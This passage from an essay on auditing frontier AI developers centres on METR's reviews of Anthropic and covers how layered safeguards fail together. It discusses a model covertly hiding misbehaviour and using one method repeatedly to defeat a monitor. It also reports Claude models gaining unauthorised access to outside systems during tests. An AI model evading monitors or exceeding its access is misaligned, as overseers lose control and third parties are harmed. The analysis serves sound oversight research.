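The review was still, in METR's words, "relatively lightweight". It relied only on the internal report, so METR did not run the safeguards or measure a joint miss rate. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

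An earlier review shows that this approach can find weaknesses in a file that looks complete. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor using a checklist to confirm only that Anthropic had done a survey would have missed these problems.

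### When several claims share one assumption

The claims in an argument can also be subject to common-cause failure. Anthropic's report first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around Anthropic's oversight. Several later claims depend on this one because they rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that little occurs. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, the evidence for all of those claims would weaken at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

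Part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of attempts. If its chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others, it will catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. But if the monitor can detect 30% of methods and the model uses the same method every time, the chance of catching at least one attempt stays at 30%, however many the model makes.

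An auditor could find out which case is closer to the truth by planting several attempts with each of several methods. If the monitor catches nearly all the attempts with some methods and none with others, repetition adds little protection. The auditor could then test whether the code reviews and blocking classifiers catch the attempts that the monitor missed.

### Access to the system and its logs

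Auditors who only read documents depend on the developer knowing what went wrong. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

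All four incidents shared a cause. The same outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake connected Claude to the open internet while it was told it was in a simulation. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, which is normal for such tests. An auditor who examined only the released product would have missed all of this, so auditors also need access to a developer's internal use of its models.

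Auditors with access to logs would have a very large number to search. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Nobody can read that many transcripts, so auditors will need automated searches as well. But this search would miss an incident if either stage missed it, and in the second stage Claude was checking the work of Claude models, so it may overlook the same problems they do. Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search is reliable. A search that detects half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. An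 auditor would learn more by planting new incidents in the logs and counting how many the search found.

Auditors also need to be able to ask questions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor looking for shared failures might ask which safeguards read the same summary of an agent's action, because that detail may not be in any file.

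### Who can publish what

METR had much more access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

But greater access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose both that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

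The withheld material mattered here too. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

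Some secrecy is reasonable for joint tests as well, because a list of harmful requests that get past every safeguard would help attackers. But the joint miss rate, its confidence interval and the number of test cases would reveal very little about how to evade the safeguards. An audit contract could allow the developer to withhold the cases but give the auditor the right to publish those figures.

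### Pressure, pay and competence

Anthropic has since loosened its control over METR's work. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks financial auditors with such ties would probably have to step aside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't end its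 supervisor's access.

The objection about authority is the strongest of these. METR's published criticism is some evidence that its social ties haven't stopped it from reporting unwelcome findings, but it can't report anything if a company stops giving it access. Only a law or a binding contract could prevent a company from doing that.

Auditors also face financial pressure. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research project, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Audit firms need to be paid, and New York's hiring-software audits suggest the risks of letting clients choose and pay their auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire and assign auditors, so that a developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

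Few people have all the skills the work needs. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to assess governance and supporting evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to judge everything. A joint test also requires some statistics and a habit of looking for shared causes, which process safety engineers have and many AI specialists may not. A mixed team is probably more realistic than a single new profession.

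### Standards for the auditors themselves

An auditor that stores developers' secrets becomes a target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a large amount of METR's credit (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. An auditor that holds test cases that defeat every safeguard at a major developer should meet security standards close to the developer's own.

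Auditors should also have to prove that they can find what they are looking for. Testing laboratories do this with proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. An accreditation body could give AI auditors a system in which two filters share an undisclosed weakness and check which auditors find it.

Different developers can also rely on the same auditor's methods. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR describes its pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one assessor makes the companies easier to compare, but a weakness in its methods could affect the findings on all four. A regulator could occasionally send in a second auditor with its own test cases.

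### Grades of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how closely the auditor looked. Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

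Such grades would make it harder to pass off a brief document review as a thorough investigation. However, they describe the depth of an audit, not the amount of risk. A thorough audit can find that a system is dangerous, and it can also test every safeguard separately and never measure how they fail together. A scale for evidence about shared failures might look like this:

| What the auditor does | What it can show about shared failures |
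|---|---|
| Reads the documents | Which safeguards share a model, vendor or input |
| Tests the complete system | The joint miss rate of one version |
| Studies logs and plants cases over several months | Whether monitors and human reviewers miss the same cases in normal use |
| Has continuous access and uses its own tools | Whether the tested version is still running, and whether the developer has hidden anything |

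An audit report could then give both the grade and the joint miss rate, so a customer could tell a good result from a superficial one.

### What a small firm could afford

METR's eleven-week project took about 27 person-weeks, roughly half a year of one person's work. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, that is about $160,000, a small expense for a leading AI developer. For a ten-person company that adds a purchased model to its booking software, it could be more than the product earns. Desai also warns that smaller firms could be priced out, and suggests matching expectations to the risk.

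Small firms could reuse much of their vendor's testing. Suppose a vendor tests its filter on 1,000 harmful actions and the filter misses 50. A customer that adds its own permission limit needs to test the limit only on those 50 actions, because the filter blocks the other 950. That test could take an afternoon. If the limit stops 40 of the 50, the other 10 get past both safeguards, for a joint miss rate of 1%.

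This works only if the customer uses the same version of the filter with the same settings, and both safeguards judge the same actions. The vendor would also have to record which cases the filter missed, since a miss rate of 5% doesn't show which 50 actions to test. The vendor will not want to share those cases with every customer, so an independent laboratory could keep them and run the customers' safeguards on them.

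Some tests can't be reused because a vendor doesn't know how attentive a customer's reviewers are, what its agent has permission to do or which harmful actions are most common in its business. A small firm would still need some test cases of its own, and people to label them. The vendor could cover most of the recurring cost by having its product retested regularly. Desai describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

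### Rules or judgement?

METR's reviews are a good argument for giving auditors discretion. No checklist writer would have thought to ask how Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer, and an auditor following fixed rules would not have found that the case for low risk depended mainly on the models' limits. Discretion also makes an audit harder to prepare for, because the developer doesn't know which weakness the auditor will pursue.

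But judgements are hard to compare and enforce. On Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a legal duty took effect at 2, whether it applied would depend on the method chosen, and a company facing a fine could fairly object.

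A company also can't easily appeal against a finding like "far from adequate", because it can't tell from the phrase how much more evidence would be enough. If an auditor measures a joint miss rate of 5% against a limit of 4%, the company can ask for a second test on new cases. Two companies with the same result would also get the same verdict, whoever audited them.

Even with numerical rules, someone has to choose the harm scenarios, decide which actions count as harmful and judge whether the test cases resemble real use. An auditor who chooses easy cases can pass almost any system without breaking a rule. A requirement could therefore specify the calculation and the pass mark, and make auditors explain their other choices in writing so that another auditor can challenge them.

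When a catastrophe is too rare to sample, the auditor can only judge the developer's argument and the evidence behind it. A regulator could reasonably respond to a bad review by demanding more evidence or delaying a release, but a fine would be much harder to defend in court.
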